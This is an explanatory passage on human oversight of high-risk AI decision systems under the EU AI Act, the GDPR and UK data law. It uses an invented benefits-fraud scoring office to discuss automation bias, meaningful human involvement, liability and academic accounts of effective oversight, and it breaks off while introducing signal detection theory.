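# Human oversight of high-risk AI: whether it works, and when a system should not be deployed

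## What is human oversight of AI, and which systems are high-risk?

Human oversight of AI means that people are assigned to monitor an AI system while it is in use and to intervene to prevent or reduce harm. Employers, banks, hospitals, police forces and welfare offices use AI systems to help make decisions about people. Laws and company policies often allow this only if a person oversees the system. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires human oversight of the systems it classes as "high-risk".

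Suppose a city's benefits office receives 1,000 claims for sickness benefit in a month, of which 50 are fraudulent. A company has sold the city an AI system that compares each claim with past claims and other records and gives it a fraud score from 0 to 100. A caseworker reviews each score beside the claimant's file, then either approves payment or sends the claim to an investigator. The office doesn't pay or investigate a claim until she has recorded her decision. The system gives a high score, 70 or more, to 120 claims, of which 40 are fraudulent and 80 are honest. If the city followed the scores alone, it would miss the other 10 fraudulent claims and investigate 80 honest people. The caseworker's role is to reduce these errors.

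Under the AI Act, the company is the provider, meaning the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The city is the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. A deployer can take on a provider's duties without meaning to. If the city had bought a general-purpose chatbot and used it to score claims, it would have changed the system's purpose, which can be enough to give it those duties, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

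An overseer is a person assigned the work of oversight. Here the city has assigned it to the caseworker, who also uses the system, but a team leader who only checks the monthly figures and never opens a claim could also be an overseer. The caseworker overrides the system when she rejects or changes an output, for instance by paying a claim that scored 85. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output, and experimenters have found it even in experienced radiologists. In the benefits office, a caseworker with this bias would refer one claim after another because of a high score, after only glancing at the file.

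Oversight is effective when it makes harm from the system less likely or less severe. Many writers say "meaningful" instead. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's watchdog for its own institutions' use of personal data, defines the two words separately. It defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the system's decisions, rather than a formality, and effective oversight as involvement with a tangible good effect on outcomes. It is hard to think of a case that would meet one definition and clearly fail the other.

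### In the loop, on the loop, in command

People who write about AI policy usually describe the overseer's position with the metaphor of a loop, and they use it loosely. "Human in the loop" can refer to an annotator who repeatedly labels a learning system's most uncertain training examples, or to a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose describing the overseer's position causally instead, by what happens if the person does nothing.

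If the caseworker in the benefits office stays at home, 1,000 claims sit in a queue. She is a human in the loop, which means that no output takes effect until a person has acted on it. Baum and Laux call her role constitutive, because her act is part of the decision. Now suppose the city changes the software so that claims below 70 go straight to payment and the rest go straight to an investigator, while the caseworker watches a screen and can pull any claim back. If she stays at home, the system processes all 1,000 claims without her. She is now a human on the loop, which means that the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Her role is corrective. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate, which has to open before anything gets through, and the second to a switch, which can redirect a process that would otherwise continue.

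Engineers have long ranked automation on scales from full human control to full machine control. On a well-known one, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. This change is bigger than one step on a scale suggests, because it reverses what happens when the human does not respond. A caseworker who falls behind delays payments if the city needs her approval, and lets errors through if she has only a veto.

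Corrective roles also differ in timing. The caseworker corrects claims before they take effect, which Baum and Laux call synchronous correction. It would still be synchronous if the city held each day's results overnight and released them after a morning review. An auditor who reads last month's decisions and has the threshold of 70 raised works asynchronously. This helps next month's claimants but not the people the city has already sent to an investigator. Anticipatory correction means setting limits in advance and revising them with experience, for example by barring the system from referring anyone who is currently in hospital. This may be the only kind available for systems that act too fast for a person to step in. Baum and Laux give the example of an emergency brake in a self-driving car, which nobody can correct in the moment, though someone can adjust how sensitive it is.

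Policy documents also use the phrase "human in command" for authority over the system as a whole, which includes deciding whether to use it, for which decisions, and when to switch it off. In the invented case, the head of the benefits office has that authority but may never see an individual score. The closest category in Baum and Laux is anticipatory correction, but being in command also covers the decision not to have the system at all.

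Baum and Laux conclude from their distinction that a compulsory sign-off is not in itself oversight. They define an overseer as someone prepared and positioned to monitor a process and to intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially. Someone who has to click "approve" before a claim can proceed is a working part of the process, and can click it without doing any of that. The same concern applies to HART, a tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, began using in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but, according to the EDPS, frequently followed the tool's recommendation, so it's unclear how much difference their review made.

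The conclusion does not fully match the AI Act's use of words. Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, includes a gate, since it requires two people to confirm an identification by certain biometric systems before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Baum and Laux do not claim to be interpreting the Act's own terms, and their distinction is useful for another reason, which is that it separates two jobs that one person may hold. The caseworker is in the loop for decisions on claims. She is on the loop for the scoring, which runs without her, though she can notice that something has gone wrong and raise the alarm. She could decide claims carefully for a year and never notice that high scores cluster in one neighbourhood, because she works on one claim at a time and the pattern is visible only across many.

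The two jobs conflict because the person who checks the process also has to keep it moving. Baum and Laux suggest having someone independent review overall patterns, or building the software to show the caseworker where her decisions depart from an independent benchmark. They also point out that a person's position does not determine how independent her judgement is. After some years with the system, the caseworker may have learned from its scores what a suspicious claim looks like. She could then override individual scores freely and still miss the same things the system misses.

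### Which systems count as high-risk

An AI system can be classed as high-risk by two routes. The first is through Annex I of the AI Act, which lists EU product laws. A system qualifies if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. *High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives toys, radio equipment and medical devices as examples of these products. In July 2026 EU lawmakers narrowed the meaning of "safety component". According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the component must be intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, and improving convenience or performance is not enough. In a drug pump, then, software that prevents an overdose would be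 a safety component, but software that only saves battery power would not.

The other route, Annex III, covers the decisions that most debates about oversight concern. It names eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services, including benefits, credit, and life and health insurance
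- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Only specific uses within these areas are high-risk, and the intended purpose decides, as the provider describes it in instructions, sales material and technical documents. A sentence in the terms of service that excludes high-risk uses doesn't help a provider whose marketing promotes them. The European Commission gives many worked examples in its draft guidelines, some of which sit close to the line:

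| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk (outside the list, or exempt) |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Ranks applicants for a recruiter, who may override the ranking | Writes a job description from tasks and skills that a recruiter has listed |
| Managing workers | Adjusts drivers' pay according to passenger ratings | Suggests busy areas to couriers, who can ignore it without penalty |
| Benefits | Answers a case handler's legal questions about one person's claim | Looks up facts for the case handler, such as the claimant's age |
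| Credit | Scores a person's creditworthiness for a mortgage | Assesses a company from its accounts and balance sheets |

The columns differ mainly in whether the output shapes the substance of a decision about a person. The invented city's system is clearly high-risk. One of the Commission's own examples is a system that flags benefit applications for possible fraud and passes them to a human case handler. The Commission treats it as high-risk because a flag alone exposes a claimant to extra scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal, whoever takes the final decision. A provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class just by adding a person to it. The Commission reasons that human oversight is a legal requirement for high-risk systems, so its presence can't be grounds for calling them low-risk.

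Providers can exempt an Annex III system from the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepares material for a later assessment. Each provider judges this for itself, under the supervision of national authorities, so it could interpret the conditions generously. No system that profiles people qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate such things as a person's reliability or behaviour, as the city's fraud score does. A bank's system that does much the same thing might still not count as high-risk, because the credit entry in Annex III excludes systems whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud.

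The Commission's guidelines are a draft and are not binding; only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The obligations apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Classifying a system as high-risk does not ban it, but other laws may still prohibit a particular use.

### Why lawmakers turned to oversight

The plainest reason for human oversight is that AI systems make mistakes. Johann Laux, speaking on a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, gives the example of a system that misreads a lung scan, where a trained radiologist might catch the error. Oversight can also make decisions fairer. A system that predicts crime may raise a person's risk level because of the neighbourhood he lives in, and a human reviewer can object to that. Under the AI Act, oversight is also meant to address risks to fundamental rights,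 which include human dignity, and many people feel that someone whose livelihood is at stake should have another person consider her circumstances. Another reason is accountability. Ali Shah of the consulting firm Accenture says on the same podcast that having someone answerable for a loan decision is central to what it means to rely on a business. Finally, oversight could increase public trust. Laux reports that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop, and that trust is a good predictor of whether they will use it.

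Oversight can achieve one of these aims without the other, though lawmakers can easily treat them as one. Suppose that half of the city's 1,000 claimants are long-time residents and half are recent immigrants, with the same amount of fraud in each group, and that 40 of the 80 honest claimants with high scores come from each. The caseworker correctly clears 40 of the 80, which halves wrongful referrals. But she finds the residents' paperwork easier to follow, and she clears 30 residents and only 10 immigrants. Her review makes the process more accurate, but the honest people who still face an investigator now include three times as many immigrants as residents, where the system alone had flagged equal numbers.

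Oversight can also improve accuracy or respect dignity without doing both. A second computer program might catch more of the wrong scores than the caseworker does, but no person would have listened to the claimants. The caseworker might instead meet all 120 people with high scores and listen carefully to each of them, but then follow the score every time. Some claimants would value the meeting even though it would not correct any errors.

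Of the aims of oversight, accountability is perhaps the easiest to turn against the overseer. If the caseworker has three minutes for each file and can't see why a score is high, the city can still blame her because she signed off on the decision. Laux cites Madeleine Elish's term for this, the "moral crumple zone", in which the human absorbs the blame and protects the technology, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. He recalls that after two Boeing crashes people first blamed the pilots, before it emerged that an automated system had kept pushing the nose down. The EDPS likewise warns deployers against adding a human to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

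Gaining public trust requires the least from the caseworker. Announcing that a person reviews every score will probably reassure people whether or not she ever catches an error. Laux calls such trust misplaced when the overseer is ineffective. A city that judged its oversight by public confidence could be satisfied even if all 80 honest claimants were sent to the investigator.

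## What does the law ask of the person who oversees?

The AI Act's rules on oversight place duties on the company that sells the fraud-scoring system (Article 14) and the city that uses it (Article 26(2)), not on the caseworker. Together, the two organisations must make sure that she can oversee the system. Data protection law is concerned with the claimant instead, and how it applies depends on whether a person made the decision.

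### What the provider and the deployer owe the overseer

Article 14 of the AI Act first requires the provider to design a high-risk system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively for as long as it is in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whether they arise from the intended use or from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. If the provider can foresee that a hurried office will use the fraud score to decide which claims to pay first, it has to plan for that too. Oversight is aimed particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality and accuracy. The caseworker is therefore meant to deal with the errors that remain despite good data and testing, and the provider is still responsible for both.

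A provider can build oversight measures into the system, where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. The company might program the screen to hide the score until the caseworker has read the file. It might also advise the city to limit how many files she handles in a day. Article 14 allows either approach or both, as long as the measures are proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The text seems to let the company leave much of the work to the city, as long as the company identifies what the city should do.

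Paragraph 4 is the closest the Act comes to a job description. The provider has to supply the system in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
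- intervene in its operation or stop it, with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Some of these are harder than they look. In the invented city, only 40 of the 120 claims that score 70 or more are fraudulent, which is one in three, but the caseworker could easily read a score of 70 as a 70 per cent chance of fraud. She can't work out the true rate from a single file, so she will probably treat high scores as stronger evidence than they are unless the company tells her the rate. If stopping the system froze every payment, sick people would be left without money, so the safe state for this office is probably one in which staff process claims by hand.

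A caseworker's power to override the system depends on the city as much as on the software. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. It doesn't specify how much training or support is enough, or how long they should spend on each file. A caseworker whose manager questions every override has little authority, even if the software has a working "reject" button.

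Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which is identifying people at a distance, such as by comparing faces on a station's cameras with a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national legislation can waive this rule as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, but a police force cannot waive it on its own. Police and border agencies are obvious users of these systems, so if many countries pass such laws, the two-person check could cover relatively few identifications.

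None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed them along with the other high-risk rules. Article 14 will apply to the city's system and the rest of Annex III from 2 December 2027, and to Annex I products from 2 August 2028. Its wording is unchanged in the AI Act's consolidated text of 27 July 2026. In the meantime, the most important general rule on human involvement in decisions about people is in data protection law.

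### Whether a person took the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Article allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. It covers simple formulas as well as AI.

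If a person really takes part in a decision, the decision is not solely automated and can fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, though a high-risk system remains high-risk under the AI Act. Organisations therefore have a reason to include a person while spending as little as possible on that person's role, and courts and regulators have had to work out when the role is too small to count.

In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21), the EU's Court of Justice addressed whether a decision can count as automated when a person is responsible for it. SCHUFA is a German credit agency whose scores lenders use in deciding on loans. The Court looked at the whole process of granting a loan instead of separating SCHUFA's calculation from the decision by a person at the bank. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, explain its criterion as whether the final decision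 was decisively based on the automated one that preceded it. If it was, the decision can count as automated even though the person responsible had full power, in form and in substance, to decide otherwise.

Suppose the caseworker at the benefits office can override any score but in practice refers every claim that scores 70 or more. Her unused power to override would probably not count as human involvement. The judgment does not settle less extreme cases. If she overrides one high score in ten after reading the files properly, it is hard to say whether the score was still decisive, and Laux and Ruschemeier note that the required level of involvement remains unclear. They conclude that a provider and a deployer could meet the AI Act's requirements on automation bias and training and still produce an automated decision under the GDPR.

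In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case brought by Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its employees reviewed such cases first. The court doubted that this review was much more than a symbolic act, and treated the deactivations as automated decisions. The ruling depended on whether Uber could show that its employees had really reviewed the cases, whereas SCHUFA concerned how heavily the person relied on the score.

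In a starker case, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. The case began in 2020 with a complaint to the French regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and when it suspended or permanently removed them for low customer ratings. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026), a consultant's commentary, reports that Uber is appealing and that the company says people are now involved in these decisions. If so, any dispute about its current practice will depend on what those people actually do.

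### The British test

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaces Article 22 of that version, which covered automated decisions. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define the phrase, but anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by means of profiling. The invented city's fraud score is a form of profiling, so the more the caseworker relied on it, the harder it would be for a British office to claim that the caseworker was meaningfully involved.

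Failing the test has milder consequences in Britain than in the EU. British organisations may now make many significant decisions without human involvement if they inform the people affected, let them make representations, give them access to human intervention and let them contest the result. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the regulator describing the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Stricter rules remain for sensitive data, such as the health records held by an office that handles sickness benefit. The office could leave decisions based on those records to software only with the claimant's explicit consent, or where a contract or a law requires them and there is a substantial public interest.

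The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* also distinguishes human involvement, which takes place while the organisation is making the decision, from human intervention, a safeguard for afterwards, when the claimant asks for a person to look again. A caseworker who opens files only after a complaint provides intervention, so the original decisions remain solely automated.

Ministers can change the test without a new Act by making regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, that declare particular kinds of case to have or lack meaningful human involvement. The 2025 Act already sets a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives a human no opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. If that test applied to the benefits office, the city could count a caseworker as human involvement even if they had the chance to intervene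 but watched the screen all month without acting on any claim.

For everyone else, the details are coming from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (March 2026), will feed into a statutory code of practice. According to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026), the draft treats meaningful involvement as active review before a decision takes effect, and courts will have to take the finished code into account where relevant. The ICO's AI auditing advice, *Human review*, adds that reviewers should have appropriate knowledge, experience, authority and independence.

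Practice seems to lag behind the law. On recruitment, Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes the ICO's view that more safeguards will need to apply than its evidence suggests are in place. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies the draft guidance, refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

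In September 2026 Parliament's cross-party Joint Committee on Human Rights called for stronger rules. In its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee found that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough for meaningful involvement or intervention. The ICO draft already implies this, but the committee expects more of a reviewer. As Crick (2026) explains in *Human rights in the loop*, the committee thinks a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that the system's output has not simply shaped. A caseworker who sees the score before she opens the file would have trouble meeting this standard, however conscientious she is. Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, would also require that the reviewer have permission and practical power to act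 on her view in the time available.

The UK Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a new AI law and a single oversight body. The Information Commissioner's Office was less convinced of the need, and said in evidence quoted in Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* that the challenges to privacy and data protection are not "insurmountable under the current legislation". The committee's recommendations do not bind the government, and Privacy International reports in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline for a reply passed with no commitments.

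### Being aware of automation bias

EU lawmakers approached the reviewer's independence differently, by writing a psychological finding into the law. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one it names. They object that the provider must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias, and that awareness may not change what anyone does.

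The company could try to comply by putting a warning in the manual or a banner above each score. The caseworker would then know that people over-rely on scores, but she might still do so herself. Psychologists mainly treat automation bias as a problem of attention, and a warning doesn't make a tired person more attentive. Some measures could help without raising awareness. If the city halved her caseload, for example, she might check the files more carefully, but the wording of Article 14 doesn't call for that.

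The duty also falls on the organisation that controls fewer of the causes. The research that Laux and Ruschemeier draw on links automation bias to tiredness, workload, task complexity, training, the social environment, whether the person has to answer for the outcome, and the design of the screen. The company controls the screen and the instructions, while the city controls most of the rest. Yet Article 26(2), on the city's duties, doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that "competence, training and support" should be read together with Article 14, so that the city must also enable awareness of the bias as far as it controls the causes. They call this reading plausible, which seems fair, but the text doesn't state it explicitly.

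Laux and Ruschemeier make a bolder argument about the provider. Article 14 begins by requiring that people can oversee the system effectively, so in their view a provider whose warning doesn't work must take other measures to reduce the bias. A provider's lawyers could reply that paragraph 4 requires only enabling awareness, and only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a clear warning and a sensible screen would be enough, whatever the caseworker then did. Laux and Ruschemeier have the stronger argument about the Article's purpose, since oversight that doesn't work in practice would protect nobody. But the narrower reading is closer to the words of paragraph 4 and costs less to follow, so many providers will probably adopt it until a court or a standard requires more.

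A law that names only one bias could also push overseers too far the other way. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that providers might protect themselves by encouraging people to distrust the system, for instance with constant notices that the output may be wrong. People already tend to trust an algorithm less than a human adviser even when the algorithm is more accurate, which is known as algorithm aversion. If the caseworker became so wary that she cleared all 120 high-scoring claims, she would spare 80 honest people an investigation and pay 40 fraudulent claims. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest, as a possible justification for the law, that lawmakers may have preferred this kind of mistake because a person made it, but the Act's history gives little insight into why lawmakers chose the one bias it names.

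The exemption for Annex III systems that only prepare material for a person's assessment leaves another gap. Article 14 does not apply to these exempt systems, so nobody has to warn the overseer about automation bias. An overseer with that bias may simply adopt what the system prepares, so that a supposedly minor tool in effect makes the decision. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that providers should have to consider Article 14's safeguards against automation bias before they claim the exemption.

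### Who is liable when it happens

Suppose the caseworker glances at each of the 120 high-scoring claims and refers them all, and 80 honest people face an investigation. The company points to the warning in its manual, and the city to her training certificate.

Under the AI Act, the company could be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, if it breached Article 14. The city would breach Article 26(2) if it had given the caseworker too little training, authority or support, although each member state decides how far to fine public bodies. Neither Article provides for a penalty against her. Where both organisations contributed, Laux and Ruschemeier find no clear way to divide the responsibility. A fine wouldn't compensate the claimants, who would have to seek damages under other law.

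The GDPR gives a clearer answer. The city decides how to use the claimants' data, so it is the "controller" and is responsible for an unlawful automated decision. A company that only supplies the system normally has no influence over that processing. Hennis adds that a contract can pass documentation and testing to a supplier, but not the duty to have a person meaningfully involved. The city could therefore lose a GDPR case even if it had followed the company's instructions exactly.

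Under either law, somebody has to prove what the caseworker was thinking, or at least what she did. A single referral shows very little, because she might have agreed with the score for good reasons. Laux and Ruschemeier think an experiment that re-enacts the office's working conditions would be too slow and expensive for most cases. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who would examine the records that the AI Act requires. Time stamps might be the most useful of these. If she had approved 120 referrals at intervals of 20 seconds, an expert could say with some confidence that she had not read the files.

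Proving automation bias also requires some idea of what the right decisions would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from hiring. A provider promises that its system will select women at a rate at least 80 per cent of that for men. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system picks four men and three women, so the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's. The result is unfair by the provider's measure, but an overseer might accept it as fair on the facts, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed ratio. A court could not easily attribute her acceptance to automation bias, because the provider's, the employer's and the law's standards of fairness might all differ.

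Fraud is simpler in this respect, because an investigator can often establish whether a claim was honest. But the city learns this only about the claims that the caseworker refers. If she trusts a low score and pays one of the ten fraudulent claims that the system missed, nobody investigates it, and her mistake may never be discovered.

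## What must be true for oversight to be effective?

The AI Act requires that people can oversee high-risk systems effectively, but it doesn't define "effectively". In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose a definition that draws on computer science, psychology, law and philosophy. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. A person can usually do this reliably only if some action would avert the harm (causal power), she knows about the harm and the action (epistemic access), she is able to carry the action out (self-control), and she wants to (fitting intentions). They define an overseer as effective if and only if she meets all four conditions.

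### Four ways to fail

Suppose the city's system gives a fraud score of 85 to an honest man. He moved house while he was ill, so his hospital letters and his claim form show different addresses. The caseworker should pay him, but if any one of the four conditions is missing, she could send him to the investigator instead.

An overseer has causal power if she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The caseworker lacks it if she reads the file, sees that the man moved and presses "reject", but the software still refers every claim above 80. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option, and a broken stop button is another example. An unattractive option is still a real one, so if the button works but her manager will complain, she has causal power but also a reason not to use it.

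Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to decide well. Suppose the button works, and the caseworker is alert and wants to be fair, but her screen shows the two addresses without the date of the move, so she concludes that the claimant is hiding something. She doesn't need to know how the software arrived at 85, as long as she can tell from the file that the claim is honest. She may need some social knowledge, such as the fact that seriously ill people often move in with relatives. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4) of the AI Act mentions interpreting a system's output but not understanding its input, which she lacks here.

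Self-control is the ability to choose any of the available actions and follow through. This time the caseworker has the whole file and has concluded that the man is honest. But it is the ninth hour of her shift, she has referred the last thirty claims, and she clicks "refer" again out of habit. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which could be so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. A tired caseworker would probably also overlook the date of the move, so fatigue can remove two conditions at once.

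An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce risks while giving due weight to the interests of everyone involved. In the last version, the caseworker knows that the man is honest and could easily pay him, but she wants to go home, and the city requires a written justification for every override and none for a referral. Sterz and colleagues expect that accountability may make people pay more attention, but may also make them avoid overrides that they would find hard to justify. A second task can distort intentions too, as when a personnel manager has to prevent unfair hiring and also invite only the best candidates. The AI Act barely covers this condition because it regulates people's actions rather than their intentions.

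A competent overseer is roughly one who knows what to do and can do it, so the four conditions already cover competence. All four come in degrees. Sterz and colleagues call an overseer effective when she is effective enough for her context, but they don't specify how much is enough.

### Is an effective overseer a morally responsible one?

Sterz and colleagues summarize their account as effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. This is true by definition, since they define a morally responsible person as one with causal power, epistemic access and self-control. But their definitions may not match what people ordinarily mean by "responsible" and "effective".

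The formula works mostly well for assigning blame. The city can't fairly blame the caseworker for the referral if it disables the button, hides the date of the move or imposes nine-hour shifts, but it can if she refers an honest man so that she can leave early. The formula therefore helps to distinguish a moral crumple zone from a real failure by the overseer. It also allows for shared responsibility, because a manager who knew about the disabled button and could have fixed it meets the same three conditions.

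A caseworker who stays up all night playing video games is a harder case. By morning she can't concentrate, so she lacks self-control and, on this definition, is not morally responsible for the referrals she makes. Most people would still blame her because she chose to stay up. If they are right, she is responsible and means well but is ineffective, so the formula fails when "responsible" has its ordinary meaning. Sterz and colleagues could reply that she is responsible for making herself unfit to work, but not for each referral.

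Good results don't always require good intentions either, but the condition on intentions seems right because Sterz and colleagues are looking for people who reduce risk reliably. Suppose the caseworker dislikes the investigator and rejects all 120 high scores to annoy him. This replaces 80 wrongful investigations with 40 wrongful payments, which reduces harm if the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. But she would have done the same if 100 of the 120 claims had been fraudulent, replacing 20 wrongful investigations with 100 wrongful payments.

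A bigger problem is that Sterz and colleagues count an overseer's knowledge as "sufficient" when it lets her achieve her objectives. If she has every power she needs, stays alert, means well and knows a great deal, but still introduces more errors than she corrects, they would say that she lacked sufficient epistemic access. This protects the definition from counterexamples, but nobody can tell whether she meets it without checking how her decisions turn out. They defend the vagueness of "sufficient" by arguing that different settings demand different amounts of knowledge and power. The four conditions are a good checklist for finding out why oversight has failed, but they are much less useful for establishing whether it works.

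### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give an older account that considers the whole system instead of the individual overseer. They developed it for the debate about weapons that select their own targets, and began to extend it to civilian systems such as self-driving cars. Like Baum and Laux, they argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, since that person might only press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. They set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

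Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. The system must get the actual case right and also be disposed to respond differently if the facts were different. They give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It did well on its pictures, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, if most past frauds happened to arrive on paper forms, the city's system might perform well for years by penalising paper, and then flag an honest woman who applies on paper because she doesn't own a computer.

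The system includes its human operators, so a caseworker who notices the problem with paper forms and corrects for it can make the system as a whole track the right reasons, even though the score alone does not. The caseworker who rejects everything out of spite can't do this, because she would make the same decisions whatever the files contained.

Tracing requires that every outcome can be traced back to at least one person involved in designing or using the system. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) divides this into three conditions. Such a person must exist, have the mental and physical capacities for her role, and be adequately aware of the role and of her responsibility. Tracing can go back to an earlier choice, as when people hold a drunk driver responsible because he chose to drink. It therefore deals with the sleepless caseworker better than the formula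 does.

Tracing can also lead to someone else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who relies on automatic collision avoidance. He should check before the flight, or have someone check, whether the equipment will let him do what he ought to do. If he neglects this and the equipment later prevents him from acting, he can be responsible for the crash. If he reasonably relied on engineers or inspectors who had not done their jobs, they may be responsible instead. By the same reasoning, the caseworker should find out whether her "reject" button works before she starts using it. If she reports that it doesn't and the city does nothing, responsibility for the referrals passes to whoever ignored her report.

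*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies both conditions to a ration shop in India that used Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, and denied someone food. It concludes that the shop failed both, because the system did not track the country's constitutional commitment to food and no identifiable person bore effective responsibility for the denial. A shopkeeper was presumably at the counter, but that alone would not have met either condition.

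The two accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same office. A system with nobody watching it could meet the tracking and tracing conditions if it responded to the right reasons and its designers understood what they had built. On Sterz and colleagues' account, it would lack effective oversight because it has no overseer. Their account is more useful to a city that wants to know whether its caseworker can do her job, while tracing is more useful for deciding who should answer for a failure she could not have prevented.

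Tracking also depends on whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals, and that people may disagree about which moral reasons are relevant. Veluwenkamp adds that the word "reasons" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, such as the caseworker's belief that several claims from one address are a sign of fraud. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If the address is a homeless shelter, the caseworker has a motivating reason but not a normative one, and a system that tracked her beliefs would copy her mistake. Veluwenkamp argues that systems should track normative reasons. This is persuasive, but it makes the condition harder to test, because it is far easier for an engineer to ask caseworkers what they believe than to establish what they ought to believe.

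### Monitoring as signal detection

Neither account specifies how good the overseer's judgement has to be. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, suggest studying this with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse decisions made on uncertain evidence. The signal is an error by the system, which the overseer has to pick out from outputs that are mostly correct. Rejecting a wrong output is a hit, accepting one is a miss, and rejecting a correct output is a false alarm. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs that she rejects.

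These rates depend on her sensitivity, meaning how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and her threshold for intervening, meaning how suspicious an output has to look before she rejects it. Because some right outputs look more suspicious than some wrong ones, she will make mistakes wherever she sets the threshold. Lowering it gives her more hits but also more false alarms.

The standard measure of sensitivity is d' (pronounced "d-prime"):

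d' = z(H) − z(F)

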